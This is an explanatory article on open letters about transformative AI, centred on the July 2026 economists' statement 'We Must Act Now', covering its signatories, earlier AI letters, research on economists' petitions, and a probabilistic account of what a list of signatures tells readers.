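# Open letters by economists and technology leaders on transformative AI: who signs them, how they are worded and what they achieve

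## The July 2026 statement and the letters that came before it

An open letter, or statement, is a short public text that a group of people sign to influence the public or policymakers. Researchers who study economists' open letters usually call them "petitions". Since 2023, economists, AI researchers and technology executives have issued several such letters about advanced AI, some only one sentence long. The main one by economists is "We Must Act Now", which four organisers released on 13 July 2026 with more than 200 signatories, including 16 Nobel laureates.

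It is about transformative AI, meaning AI able to change the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The definition is based only on economic effect, so it doesn't specify how such a system would work or whether it would resemble a human mind.

### Letters, surveys, reports and lobbying

The organisers of an open letter write a fixed text and invite people to sign it. Those invited can sign or decline but cannot register partial agreement, and a signature commits them only to the text. After its 2023 letter on AI, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published explanatory notes, *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), with a warning that the notes did not necessarily reflect the signatories' views. A signature does not commit the signatory's employer either. Buie-Moltz's *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National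 Statement on AI and the Economy*, the University of Virginia's account of "We Must Act Now", attributes the views in the statement to its individual signatories.

In a survey, unlike a letter, the surveyor chooses the respondents, asks them all the same question and publishes the full spread of answers. In June 2026 The Wall Street Journal asked 16 leading economists what AI would do to the number of jobs. Eight expected no net change, five expected losses and three expected growth, according to Platformer's *The loudest warning about AI and jobs yet*. If the five who expected losses had published a letter instead, readers would have seen their names and nothing about the other eleven economists. Readers usually learn that someone declined to sign a letter only if that person explains the decision publicly, as McAfee (2026) did for "We Must Act Now" in *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*.

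In a commissioned report, the authors answer questions set by a government or institution, at length and with evidence that others can check. A letter of a few sentences has no room for evidence, so readers have to judge it largely by who signed it, which makes it important to check the signatures. The Future of Life Institute puts every signature it publishes through an email check, spam and duplicate filters, and a staff review. It labels signatories "verified" only if it has contacted them directly or they have declared their support in public.

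Lobbyists press particular officials about particular bills, often in private and for pay. The line between lobbying and open letters is less firm here, because campaigners can use a letter as one of their tools. In October 2023, the Future of Life Institute and the youth organisation Encode Justice issued a joint letter supporting three specific US policies. "We Must Act Now" proposes no bill or programme that anyone could lobby for.

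### "We Must Act Now"

The organisers are all economists, but only two were working full-time at universities when the statement came out. Erik Brynjolfsson is a professor at Stanford University and directs its Digital Economy Lab, which published the press release. Ajay Agrawal is a professor at the University of Toronto's Rotman School of Management. Anton Korinek, a professor at the University of Virginia, was on leave from the university and working as head of Transformative AI Economic Studies at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. He had joined the company in March 2026, according to *Over 200 experts call for urgent action to tackle AI's economic impact* (2026), a Reuters story carried by BNN Bloomberg. Tom Cunningham is a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do.

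The text has 88 words, in four sentences and three numbered points:

1. AI "may become radically more powerful" within ten years.
2. The result could be an economic transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution and much faster. The risks include large-scale job displacement, and the opportunities include "major gains in living standards".
3. Economists, policymakers and technology leaders "must act now". They need to study how transformative AI would affect the economy, and to create "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer it towards complementing people and benefiting society.

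The first two points concern what may or could happen, while the third is about what people must do. The 88-word statement contains no argument linking the possibility to the duty, but Korinek gave one in the press release, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). He argued that societies had decades to adapt to each of steam, electricity and computers but may have only a few years to adapt to AI, and that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". On this view, uncertainty about AI is itself a reason to prepare, because institutions take longer to build than the transformation may take to arrive. A reader who expects slower change, or who thinks existing institutions can adapt as they go, can accept the first point and still reject the third.

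The third point also combines two requests. The first is for more research, which few economists would oppose in their own field. The second is for steering, which means using incentives, rules or institutions to push AI development towards some uses, especially those that complement workers. Steering requires someone to be able to tell better uses from worse ones early enough to act.

The organisers' comments in the release emphasise different halves of that point. Cunningham spoke of driving in fog and wanted a coordinated effort "to bring clarity to a confusing situation". (Lichtenberg (2026), in *'We are driving in the fog'*, wrongly credited the remark to Korinek.) Agrawal went much further, saying that whether AI raises living standards broadly or concentrates wealth depends on how societies redesign their political and economic systems now. Brynjolfsson wanted to guide AI to complement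 people instead of imitating them, but also told The New York Times that better data was among his highest priorities. These views are all compatible with the 88-word statement, partly because it names no policies, an omission that Poets&Quants' *Dozens of B-School Profs Warn We Must Act Now* (2026) pointed out on the day of release.

Counts of the signatories varied from the first morning. The Washington Examiner's *Top economists and AI leaders warn of 'unprecedented transformation'* gave "almost 200", while the organisers gave more than 200. Reuters counted 15 Nobel laureates in a story published before 7:30 a.m. US Eastern time. The Associated Press story in ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026), from noon the same day, gave 16, as did the organisers' release. A late signature would explain the difference, though Reuters may have miscounted. Most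 later coverage repeated the figure of 16.

The list then grew about ninefold in two days. Forbes (2026) reported close to 1,800 signatories on 15 July, and Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* reported "approaching 2,000" in the same week, the highest figure in the press coverage. The later signatories joined a statement that was already in the news and already carried the laureates' names. The sixteen laureates made up about 8 per cent of the launch list but, unless more laureates joined afterwards, less than 1 per cent of the longer one. Reporters based their descriptions of the signatories mainly on the launch list, which also included technology executives and academics of the political left and right.

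### What economists knew about AI and jobs that month

In July 2026 the United States had no jobs crisis that anyone could trace to AI. The Yale Budget Lab, a non-partisan research centre, had reported in June that it found no connection between measures of AI use and changes in employment or unemployment. But there were signs of trouble for people early in their careers, the best known of which came from the Canaries Dashboard. Brynjolfsson's lab runs the dashboard with the research arm of the payroll company ADP, and it covers 4.6 million workers in more than 730 occupations. Platformer reported that, in the dashboard's July figures, jobs in the occupations most exposed to AI had shrunk by 0.5 per cent, while those in the least exposed had grown by 0.2 per cent. Early-career jobs were down 2.7 per cent that year, while jobs for people aged 35 to 40 were up 1.6 per cent. Job postings in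 software development had risen by 15 per cent since February 2025, but senior roles accounted for 71 per cent of the increase.

These are small effects, and economists did not agree on how to measure them. Most of this research centres on "exposure" to AI. Torsten Slok, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who did not sign the statement, had argued a week earlier that researchers were using five competing measures of it. Some count what workers do with AI tools, others what AI could do in theory, and the theoretical measures are systematically higher. Lichtenberg reports that Slok found the five measures differed most for the jobs that people most often call at risk, such as telemarketers, tax preparers and writers. The leading evidence of early damage also came from the lab of the statement's lead organiser, so the dashboard and the statement are not independent warnings,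 though that is no reason to dismiss the evidence.

The statement was news because it showed a change in economists' views, rather than because of any new finding. For years they had met predictions of mass job loss with scepticism, pointing to earlier technologies that had destroyed some jobs and created others. In April, the New York Times article *Economists Once Dismissed the A.I. Job Threat, but Not Anymore* (2026) had already reported that economists still saw no disruption of the labour market, but were increasingly convinced that it would come and that policymakers were unprepared for it. In July two of the most prominent sceptics, Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), signed the statement. According to The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can't see*, Acemoglu still doubted that AI would move as fast as its promoters claim,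 but recent advances had made him more worried. The timing also made the statement more newsworthy, because the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had softened their own forecasts of job losses only days before.

Evidence published after the release has not settled the matter. In August Brynjolfsson and his co-authors revised the paper behind the dashboard, using a larger dataset. In its headline announcing the results, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported no widespread displacement, but an AI employment gap for young workers that had widened to 19 per cent.

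### Earlier letters on AI

Brynjolfsson had signed a similar letter eleven years before. In June 2015, a group of 16 technologists, economists and investors asked for changes in public policy, new business models that would spread prosperity more widely, and research on the effects of digital technology in *Open Letter on the Digital Economy* (Brynjolfsson, McAfee and colleagues, 2015), which MIT Technology Review published. The policy areas ranged from education and infrastructure to trade and immigration (Wladawsky-Berger, 2015). The letter opens by comparing digital innovations to earlier technologies, saying they are remaking the economy "just as steam, electricity, and internal combustion did before them". The 2026 statement makes a much stronger comparison, describing a transformation that could exceed the Industrial Revolution and take far less time. Michael Spence, a Nobel laureate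 in economics, signed both texts. McAfee, Brynjolfsson's long-standing co-author, declined to sign the 2026 statement and published his own edited version of it.

Economists did not lead the next letters. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute issued the Pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), and asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It collected 31,810 signatures. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research and advocacy organisation, released the Extinction statement, whose signatories want the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

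The Extinction statement is a single sentence, and its organisers were unusually open about its purpose. The stated aims of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* are to open up discussion of severe risks that people find difficult to raise, and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts take those risks seriously. A fact is common knowledge when everyone in a group knows it and knows that the others know it too. A researcher who worries about extinction may keep quiet for fear of looking foolish, and a public list of respected colleagues with the same worry reduces that fear. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, and so did Brynjolfsson.

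Some of the letters that followed made stronger demands. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released the Superintelligence statement (its website gives the date as 22 September), which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably. The statement has 134,015 signatures by the institute's count, more than four times as many as the Pause letter. On 24 March 2026, a coalition whose organisers had left out industry representatives issued the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which makes specific demands intended to make AI serve people and strengthen communities instead of replacing workers in ever more roles. "We Must Act Now" followed less than four months later. It has a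 related aim, AI that complements people, but its signatories include company executives and it makes no specific demands.

For any of these letters to change what a government or company does, several things have to happen in order. The organisers assemble a list of names that readers will respect. Readers infer from the names what experts in general believe, and from the text what those experts have agreed on. Journalists, colleagues and opponents respond to the text, sometimes to a single word in it. An official or executive then decides whether to act. The process can fail at any step. For example, readers may be impressed by the names but misjudge how many experts agree, and a legislator whom the letter persuades may find nothing in it to enact.

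## Who signs, and why

Economists were signing open letters long before they wrote any about AI, and two teams of researchers have studied the lists of signatories. Both teams found that economists who sign often almost always stick to one political side. "We Must Act Now" is unusual because its signatories include well-known people from both sides.

### Two camps of petition signers

In *Economist Petitions*, Hedengren, Klein and Milton (2010) collected 35 US petitions from 1994 to 2009, with 10,792 signatures from 6,030 people. They classed 15 as free-market because they judged that these would increase economic liberty (by opposing trade protection, for example), and 13 as interventionist because they judged that these would reduce it (by raising the minimum wage, for example). They set the other seven aside.

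Then they checked how often the same person had signed on both sides. Hedengren and Klein gave the figures in a summary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The 63 economists who had signed at least eight free-market petitions had signed such petitions 564 times in all, and interventionist ones five times. The 102 economists who had signed at least four interventionist petitions had signed such petitions 461 times, and free-market ones 16 times. Of the 589 people who had signed three or more free-market petitions, one had also signed three interventionist ones. Five laureates, including Milton Friedman and Vernon Smith, had each signed at least three free-market petitions and no interventionist ones. Six others, including Kenneth Arrow and Joseph Stiglitz, had each signed at least two interventionist petitions, and had only three free-market signatures between them.

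These figures describe frequent signers. Only about 14 per cent of the people in the data had signed three or more petitions on one side, and someone who signs a single petition cannot appear on both sides. The categories are also open to dispute, since many supporters of a minimum wage would deny that it reduces anyone's liberty. Hedengren and Klein say they classified the petitions before they had any results. Even if their categories are slanted, the split is still informative, because the same names would have appeared on both sides if the distinction had meant nothing to the signatories.

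Beyer and Pühringer (2019), in *Divided we stand?*, avoided the problem of categories by grouping petitions according to who had signed them. They gathered 68 policy petitions and nine letters or lists of names for or against presidential candidates, all from the United States between 2008 and 2017. These had 14,979 signatures from 6,458 people, most of them economists. (The American Economic Association has about 20,000 members.) They then built a network linking each person to the petitions they had signed, in which petitions with many signatories in common are close together. The method assumes that people who sign two petitions see them as politically compatible, which is reasonable for most pairs but may not be true of all.

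About 60 per cent of the people had signed only one petition and so linked none together. Without them, the network had 2,565 people and fell into two large groups with a small one in between. Beyer and Pühringer counted 37 liberal petitions (in the American sense, left of centre), 27 conservative and 13 non-partisan. They drew the boundaries partly by eye and partly with two standard measures. The clustering coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1, is high when a petition's signatories mostly sign the same few other petitions. Closeness centrality is high when a short chain of shared signatories connects a petition to the rest of the network. Partisan petitions have high clustering and low closeness, and non-partisan ones have the reverse.

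The conservative group was more tightly knit. Its signatories signed an average of 4.6 of its 27 petitions, while those in the liberal group signed 3.6 of 37. Among the 781 economists who signed five or more petitions of any kind, conservative petitions collected 48 per cent more signatures than liberal ones. Yet surveys of the profession find two or three Democrats for every Republican. Either conservative economists sign more often or their organisers are better at finding them, so the number of names on a petition is a poor guide to how many economists agree with it.

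The petition that drew most widely from both sides of the political divide was a 2017 letter on the benefits of immigration. It had 1,469 signatories, the most in the collection, and 57 per cent of them had signed none of the others. A letter supporting the auction of carbon permits and a 2016 letter against voting for Donald Trump also relied on people who rarely sign petitions. A petition against steel tariffs drew from both sides too, but had only 15 signatories, all former chairs of the President's Council of Economic Advisers. Both this petition and the immigration letter said that their signatories included "Republicans and Democrats alike".

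Economists agreed far less on taxes and public spending. Of the 41 petitions on fiscal policy, only four fell between the camps. Two of these responded to the 2008 financial crisis, one supporting government intervention and the other expressing concern about it. Beyer and Pühringer suggest that economists' uncertainty at the time briefly weakened the usual divisions.

They also looked separately at 62 economists with a Nobel prize, a John Bates Clark Medal (the main American award for younger economists) or a past presidency of the American Economic Association. Of the living Americans who qualified, 78 per cent had signed at least one petition or endorsement, and the average was 5.3. Thirty-three mainly signed liberal petitions, 11 conservative and 17 non-partisan. Only Robert Lucas had signed both liberal and conservative petitions, and his only liberal one was the letter against Trump.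 An organiser who gets sixteen laureates to sign has therefore recruited people who are quite used to such requests, though recruiting from both camps is harder.

Some of this division must come from the organisers. Think tanks started many of the petitions, and they write first to economists they already know, so a free-market economist may never have had the chance to turn down a union-backed letter. But recruitment can't explain all of it, because economists' politics can also be predicted from their academic writing. Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2024) matched economists' petition signatures and campaign donations with the text of their academic articles, and trained a program to predict the politics from the text. In an earlier version, Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2022) reported good predictions even for economists whose politics were not in the program's training data.

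### The 2026 list

More than half of the 200-odd people on the launch list were economists, according to SiliconANGLE's *Prominent economists, tech executives call for new regulatory approach to AI* (2026). To show the list's political range, Axios named Paul Krugman on the left, and the historian Niall Ferguson and the economist Tyler Cowen on the right. Stiglitz also signed. Former officials who signed included Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve; Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers; Gita Gopinath, previously the second-ranking official at the International Monetary Fund; and Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary.

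Like the rare petitions that draw signatures from different camps, this one has many signatories who are not economists, and it avoids taxes and spending, as the immigration letter did. But it seems to have few signatories on the right, and a few famous names can show that a list is broad but not that it is balanced. Ferguson isn't an economist. Cowen and Alex Tabarrok, the other free-market economist whose signature drew comment, are colleagues at George Mason University and write the same blog. Checking the balance would require looking up all 200 names in the petition data and counting how many come from each camp.

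David Henderson, one of the three most frequent signers of free-market petitions in the 2010 study, did not see the statement as neutral. In *This is something*, he agreed with its first two points but objected to the word "steer", which sounded to him "an awful lot like government control". He was somewhat disappointed that Cowen had signed and more disappointed that Tabarrok had. The 2008 petitions may be the best comparison. AI policy is new enough that economists have not yet taken sides on particular measures, and the two camps could reappear as soon as someone proposes a tax or a licensing scheme.

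The signatories include earlier sceptics such as Daron Acemoglu, who had told Fortune that much of the talk about AI and productivity was "brainless", as Lichtenberg recalled on the day of release. Brynjolfsson had told the same magazine that many of Acemoglu's projections puzzled him. Acemoglu signed mainly because the letter called for steering AI, which he said he had been urging for over a decade. Noahpinion, the blog of the economics writer Noah Smith, quotes his explanation, in which he also says he helped revise the text. He thinks the AI companies' pursuit of artificial general intelligence amounts to a plan to displace people from meaningful work, and someone with that view can want AI redirected whether progress is fast or slow.

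Yoshua Bengio, one of the computer scientists behind modern AI, gave a different reason. He thought it "highly plausible" that AI would drastically transform economies and wanted democratic choices to guide the change instead of market forces, according to the Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Michael Spence stressed uncertainty about how large the effects would be and when they would come. The three men signed the same 88 words for rather different reasons: dislike of AI's current direction, expectations about where it will lead, and uncertainty about its effects.

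About a fifth of the launch list came from business schools. Ethier (2026), in *Dozens Of B-School Profs Warn*, found 40 professors whose main post was at a business school, including six from Harvard, four from MIT and three from HEC Paris. Most work on AI, labour markets, innovation or entrepreneurship. At least five of the first signatories were on the faculty of the University of Virginia, Korinek's university, according to Buie-Moltz.

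Employees of AI companies were a smaller but more conspicuous group. Silicon Canals named a dozen from the three leading American developers, including Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Several of the others do economic research for their companies. All signed as individuals.

Absences are harder to interpret, because a person may have refused, missed the invitation or never received one. Ethier found no current business-school dean on the list, but that may only mean that deans avoid public controversy. Reporters listing the best-known signatories did not mention Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic or Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. All three had signed the Extinction statement in 2023, and their names would almost certainly have led the coverage if they had signed this one. The organisers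 described the signatories as economists and AI researchers from leading universities and AI research organisations, so the list is unlikely to include many trade unionists or employers outside the technology industry, although the statement is largely about their workplaces.

### How organisers gather the names

Organisers usually approach important signatories privately before releasing a letter and open it to others afterwards. Brynjolfsson wrote to McAfee in the week before "We Must Act Now" came out, according to *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*. Smith heard about it from a friend who asked him to sign. Such personal requests can be hard to turn down, and friends less determined than McAfee probably signed. He declined even though he had worked with Brynjolfsson for 15 years, called him a great friend, and wrote that he "wanted to want to" sign.

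The Pause letter went through the same stages. Staff of the Future of Life Institute wrote it in consultation with Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI organisations. Everyone else learned of it only when the institute asked them to sign. The institute had approached hundreds of researchers and people in the industry weeks before the release.

False names get in once the public can sign. While the Pause letter was still under embargo, someone shared it on social media, and pranksters or opponents began adding names. Gorrell reported in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* that Altman and Bill Gates soon appeared at the top of the list. Altman's name was the more damaging because it made him appear to be asking his own company to stop work. Anthony Aguirre of the institute told Gorrell that both signatures were fake and that staff had removed them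 and tightened their checks. After the embargo ended, Altman's name reappeared and the rapper Ja Rule's was added. With more than 1,100 names showing, the institute stopped displaying new ones until its checks could catch up.

Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'* reports that the false names also included Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who announced that he disagreed with the letter. LeCun did sign "We Must Act Now" three years later. The pranks also cast doubt on the genuine signatures of Elon Musk and others, and people working in AI told Gorrell that they "didn't trust any of it". The organisers of the 2026 statement faced the same kind of checking when some 1,600 names arrived in two days, though by then reporters had already written about the launch list.

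### Signing without agreeing

A genuine signature can mean much less than full agreement. In spring 2023 two MIT students asked early signatories of the Pause letter why they had signed. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and nearly all the early ones with links to MIT, 143 people in total. They received 37 contributions, 21 of them interviews.

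Almost none of these people had much hope of a six-month pause, the letter's central demand, when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anyone who signed had expected a pause. Most did not share the letter's apocalyptic fears either. The computer scientist Ricardo Baeza-Yates thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

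All of these signatories thought that AI companies were moving too fast, and they signed to say so publicly. Some hoped the letter would help the developers. Peter Reiner, a professor at the University of British Columbia, thought it gave companies "some cover" for being cautious when none of them wanted to slow down alone. Others wanted to reach regulators. Alan Winfield said that a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would, and he signed to draw attention to the risks. Many were worried about misinformation, job losses or the concentration of power, and hardly at all about extinction. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, said that nobody agrees with everything in such a document, so people weigh it up and sign if "on average the sentiment is aligned" with their beliefs.

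Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge selection bias in their sample. They heard only from people who had signed, so the study leaves out researchers who shared the concern but rejected the pause. Three-quarters of the people they contacted didn't reply, and those with complicated reasons for signing may have been keener to explain themselves than those who simply agreed. They also asked their questions weeks after the letter's release, when no leading company had paused and it was easier for signatories to say they had never expected a pause. The study shows that some prominent signatories thought the letter's main demand was unrealistic or mistaken, but not what share of all signatories had doubts.

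Henderson's rule is much stricter. In an Econlib post about the 2010 petition study, he wrote that he refuses to sign if he disagrees with an important statement in the text, even when he favours the conclusion. He also refuses if he agrees with the text but finds it misleading, which is why he once declined to sign a petition against a tax on Californian oil producers, although he opposed the tax. Under Henderson's rule, Vardi would not have signed the Pause letter. Readers of a list of signatories cannot tell which rule each person followed.

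Smith refused to sign "We Must Act Now" because he feared that the organisers would later publish specific policies and that people would connect him with those policies, since few readers would remember who had signed which statement. Vague wording makes a text easy to sign, but it put Smith off because he could not tell what his name would end up supporting.

Cowen's record is harder to interpret. In a 2010 Marginal Revolution post, *Economists' petitions*, he asked readers to help Hedengren, Klein and Milton find more petitions for their study. He had signed one or two himself but generally disliked signing them, partly because "I don't understand the game I am playing in doing so". He also wondered whether institutions used petitions to influence the world, to show which economists were on their side, or just as an excuse to contact them.

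Thirteen years later, Cowen criticized the Extinction statement in a June 2023 newspaper column, *What the AI 'extinction' warning gets wrong*, predicting that it would produce more backlash than agreement. Many signatories were building AI, so he expected the public to ask why they didn't just stop. They came mostly from the West Coast, with a few clusters elsewhere, and he thought a congressional aide would want to know where the community bankers and car dealers were. The statement made no policy recommendations, which suggested to him that the group could agree on nothing more. He thought the word "extinction" would lead national security officials, whose priority is to defeat foreign rivals, to take over the issue.

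Much of this also applies to "We Must Act Now". It is short and recommends no policies, some of its signatories work for AI developers, and they aren't car dealers. Cowen signed it anyway, most likely because of its subject. He wrote in 2023 that he did not believe AI posed a risk of extinction, whereas the 2026 statement is about economic change. His complaints in 2023 were also mostly about tactics, and he may have thought sixteen laureates would be more persuasive in Washington than a group of AI engineers. Or the people who asked him to sign may have persuaded him, as often happens with open letters.

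### Do the signatories gain from it?

Two critics of the 2026 statement argued that it serves the people who signed it. The political scientist Dave Karpf called it "a request for research funding". He wrote that nearly all academic economists would agree that AI might improve, that this might affect the economy and that economists should study it, just as nearly all political scientists would sign a letter asking for more political science. John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, made the same charge on a Cato Institute podcast. He thought it absurd to ask for more research when so many papers on AI were already coming out, many of them from the Stanford lab behind the statement, and asked what market failure was holding such research back.

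The organisers do have a stake in the subject. Besides running his lab, Brynjolfsson co-founded Workhelix with McAfee. The company helps organisations understand how AI is changing them. But McAfee, who has the same interest in Workhelix and was enthusiastic about the call for research, refused to sign because of what the statement says about steering. Research funding is also an unlikely motive for many of the signatories. Bernanke, Krugman and Raimondo have little to gain from a new grant programme in AI economics, and the statement does not mention money.

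The best answer to Cochrane's question about market failure is that good data on who is losing work is what economists call a public good. Brynjolfsson wants better data, as Platformer noted. If it were public, it would benefit every government, worker and firm, so no single firm has much reason to pay for it, which makes it a textbook case for public money. Cochrane would probably reply that economists are bad at predicting the effects of new technologies however much they are paid, and he pointed to the poor quality of research on the economics of climate change a century ahead. That is a good argument against long-range forecasts, but a weaker one against counting jobs as they appear and disappear, as Brynjolfsson's dashboard does.

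Karpf also thinks that AI companies depend on a public sense that enormous change is coming soon, and that they need a new manifesto, product demonstration or open letter every few months to sustain it. In his view, the text of "We Must Act Now" hardly matters compared with its alarming title and the names of the Nobel laureates who signed it, several of them sceptics. Cochrane added that companies that are losing money and looking for investors have an obvious reason to say that AI will be incredibly powerful.

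Such letters bring the industry attention, but that attention is not necessarily welcome. McAfee objected to the statement partly because it put job losses ahead of higher living standards, at a time when politicians of both parties were already turning against AI. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had just softened their forecasts of job losses, which would be odd if they wanted to keep people alarmed. Acemoglu signed because he wants the companies to change course. Karpf's theory is also hard to disprove, since any public warning about AI, sincere or not, would fit it. The strength of his criticism depends largely on whether he is right that the transformation of the economy is a fairy tale. If it is coming, a letter that keeps people talking about it is useful regardless of who else benefits.

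Cochrane's most specific accusation is that AI companies want regulation to protect them from competitors. They have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on models that go out of date within months, and rules that make it harder for new firms to enter would help them recover the money. He said bankers have long asked for regulation that turned out to help banks. The statement does not call for a licensing or approval scheme, but "guardrails" could include one. Ryan Bourne, the podcast's host, said that at least two signatories favour making developers convince a regulator that a model is safe before they release it. He did not say whether they work for AI companies. Friar, Dean and Clark can sign a sentence about guardrails without hurting their employers. The bills those employers support or oppose would be better evidence, as would whether a smaller competitor could afford to comply with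 them.

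## What readers infer from a list of names

The names on an open letter affect how likely readers think its claims are to be true and what share of experts they believe agree, which is called perceived consensus. A signature from someone who has warned about AI for years should change a reader's mind less than one from someone who has long dismissed such warnings, and readers can use probability theory to work out how much less.

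### A worked example

The likelihood ratio of a signature is the probability that a person would sign if the claim were true, divided by the probability that they would sign if it were false. People deciding whether to sign can't be sure the claim is true, but if it is, they have probably seen more evidence for it, and more of them will be willing to sign. If the ratio is 1, the person was equally likely to sign either way, so a reader learns nothing about the claim from the signature.

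As an invented example, suppose a letter claims that AI will transform the economy within ten years, and a reader gives this a 30 per cent chance of being true. The odds are then 0.30 to 0.70, or about 0.43. To take account of a signature, the reader multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio and converts the result back into a probability.

A habitual worrier would sign with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.7 if it is false. The ratio is 1.29, so the signature raises the reader's odds to 0.55 and their probability from 30 to 36 per cent. A known sceptic would sign with probability 0.4 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. The sceptic is less likely to sign in either case, but the ratio is 4, so this signature raises the reader's probability from 30 to 63 per cent. Six worriers, each deciding independently, would have to sign to move the reader further than this one sceptic.

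| What the reader learns | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Reader's belief (starting from 30%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A worrier signs | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.29 | 35.5% |
| A worrier declines | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 12.5% |
| A sceptic signs | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 | 63.2% |
| A sceptic declines | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 22.2% |
| Ten independent worriers sign | 0.35 | 0.03 | 12.3 | 84.1% |
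| Ten worriers sign, all following one source | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.29 | 35.5% |
| A sceptic signs a weaker text | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 32.5% |

Ten worriers can be strong evidence only if they are independent. Their ratios then multiply to about 12, and the reader ends at 84 per cent. If all ten rely on the same report or the same admired colleague, the other nine will sign whenever the first does, so ten signatures are no more evidence than one. Most real lists are somewhere in between. If the ten were two groups of five, each following its own source, the combined ratio would be 1.65 and the reader would reach 41 per cent.

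The mix of signatories also affects how much agreement readers perceive. Readers may imagine experts ranked from the most worried about AI to the least. They learn little about anyone else when people at the worried end sign, but when someone near the sceptical end signs, they are likely to conclude that most of the experts in between agree too. Journalists at The Next Web drew this kind of conclusion in July 2026, when they found the signatures on "We Must Act Now" more interesting than its warning and announced that the sceptics had "blinked".

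The conclusion is wrong if the sceptic signed for some other reason. Acemoglu, for example, signed mainly to support steering, which he had never doubted. His signature is better evidence about how fast AI will change the economy, since he had doubted that the change would be fast. But that evidence is also weaker than it looks if his support for steering was enough to make him sign.

### Softer wording and surprising names

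Organisers who want a sceptic's name can soften the text. Suppose they change "will transform the economy" to "may transform the economy", and that the sceptic would sign the new version with probability 0.9 if the original claim is true and 0.8 if it is false. The ratio of these two probabilities is 1.125, down from 4 for the original wording, so the signature raises the reader's probability that the original claim is true only from 30 to about 33 per cent.

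If the organisers also give the claim a 30 per cent chance, the vaguer wording raises their probability of getting the sceptic's signature from 19 to 83 per cent. Vague wording therefore attracts surprising signatories but makes their signatures weaker evidence for the claim. The organisers still gain if readers recognise the sceptic but don't notice how little the text commits its signatories to. Those readers will keep using the old ratio of 4 and give the claim a 63 per cent chance, about twice what they should.

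### The people who did not sign

A published list also leaves out everyone who declined to sign, and the number of refusals can determine whether the signatures are evidence for the claim or against it. Suppose the organisers invite ten known sceptics to sign the stronger text and one accepts. A reader who sees only that name will raise their belief in the claim to 63 per cent. If the reader also knew about the nine refusals, the ten decisions together would have a likelihood ratio of about 0.10, and the reader's belief would fall to 4 per cent. With two signatures out of ten it would be 21 per cent, and with three, 62 per cent.

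A careful reader can allow for this even without the numbers. If the organisers asked ten sceptics and would have publicised any who accepted, their chance of getting at least one was 99 per cent if the claim is true and 65 per cent if it is false. Learning only that some sceptic signed is then about 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, which brings the reader's confidence in the claim to 40 per cent instead of 63.

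A list of signatories leaves out the number of people who had the chance to sign. The headline of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's release gave the number of laureates who had joined, but readers also need to know how many the organisers had asked. The table's ratios for declining apply only to people who read the text and decided against it, not to those who never saw it or who avoid all petitions.

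When a list grows after publication, the later signatures may not be independent of the earlier ones. Some of the later signatories of "We Must Act Now" no doubt had good reasons of their own, but others were probably relying on the laureates, as readers were. Giving those signatures full weight would count the laureates' opinions more than once.

### Biased advisers

In *The value of biased information* (1985), the political scientist Randall Calvert worked out when a rational decision maker should listen to a biased adviser. Advice is useful only if it might change the decision, and for some decisions only a biased adviser's advice could change it.

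Suppose, using the same invented numbers, that a minister will fund a programme to prepare for AI only if the claim seems more likely than not, and initially puts its probability at 30 per cent. If the minister asks the worrier to endorse the claim, a yes would raise that estimate to 36 per cent and a no would lower it to 12.5 per cent. The minister would not fund the programme in either case, so gains nothing by asking. The sceptic will usually say no, which would lower the estimate to 22 per cent, but a yes would raise it to 63 per cent and the minister would fund the programme.

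A minister who starts at 70 per cent and already plans to pay for the programme is in the opposite position. If the sceptic declines to endorse the claim, the minister's estimate falls only to 61 per cent and the programme goes ahead, but if the worrier declines, it falls to 44 per cent and the minister cancels. Each minister therefore does best to consult the adviser who shares their leaning. Calvert showed that a rational decision maker may choose sources this way even if biased advice is no easier to get than neutral advice and has no value in itself. So sceptics' names on an AI letter matter most to officials inclined to do nothing, while officials already worried would learn more from hearing that a fellow worrier had refused to sign.

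Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the idea to foreign policy. An adviser who opposes a proposal of the kind they usually favour warns a leader of harm in a way that a neutral adviser could not. Myers thought such warnings were especially useful to leaders whom voters hold responsible for foreign policy mistakes.

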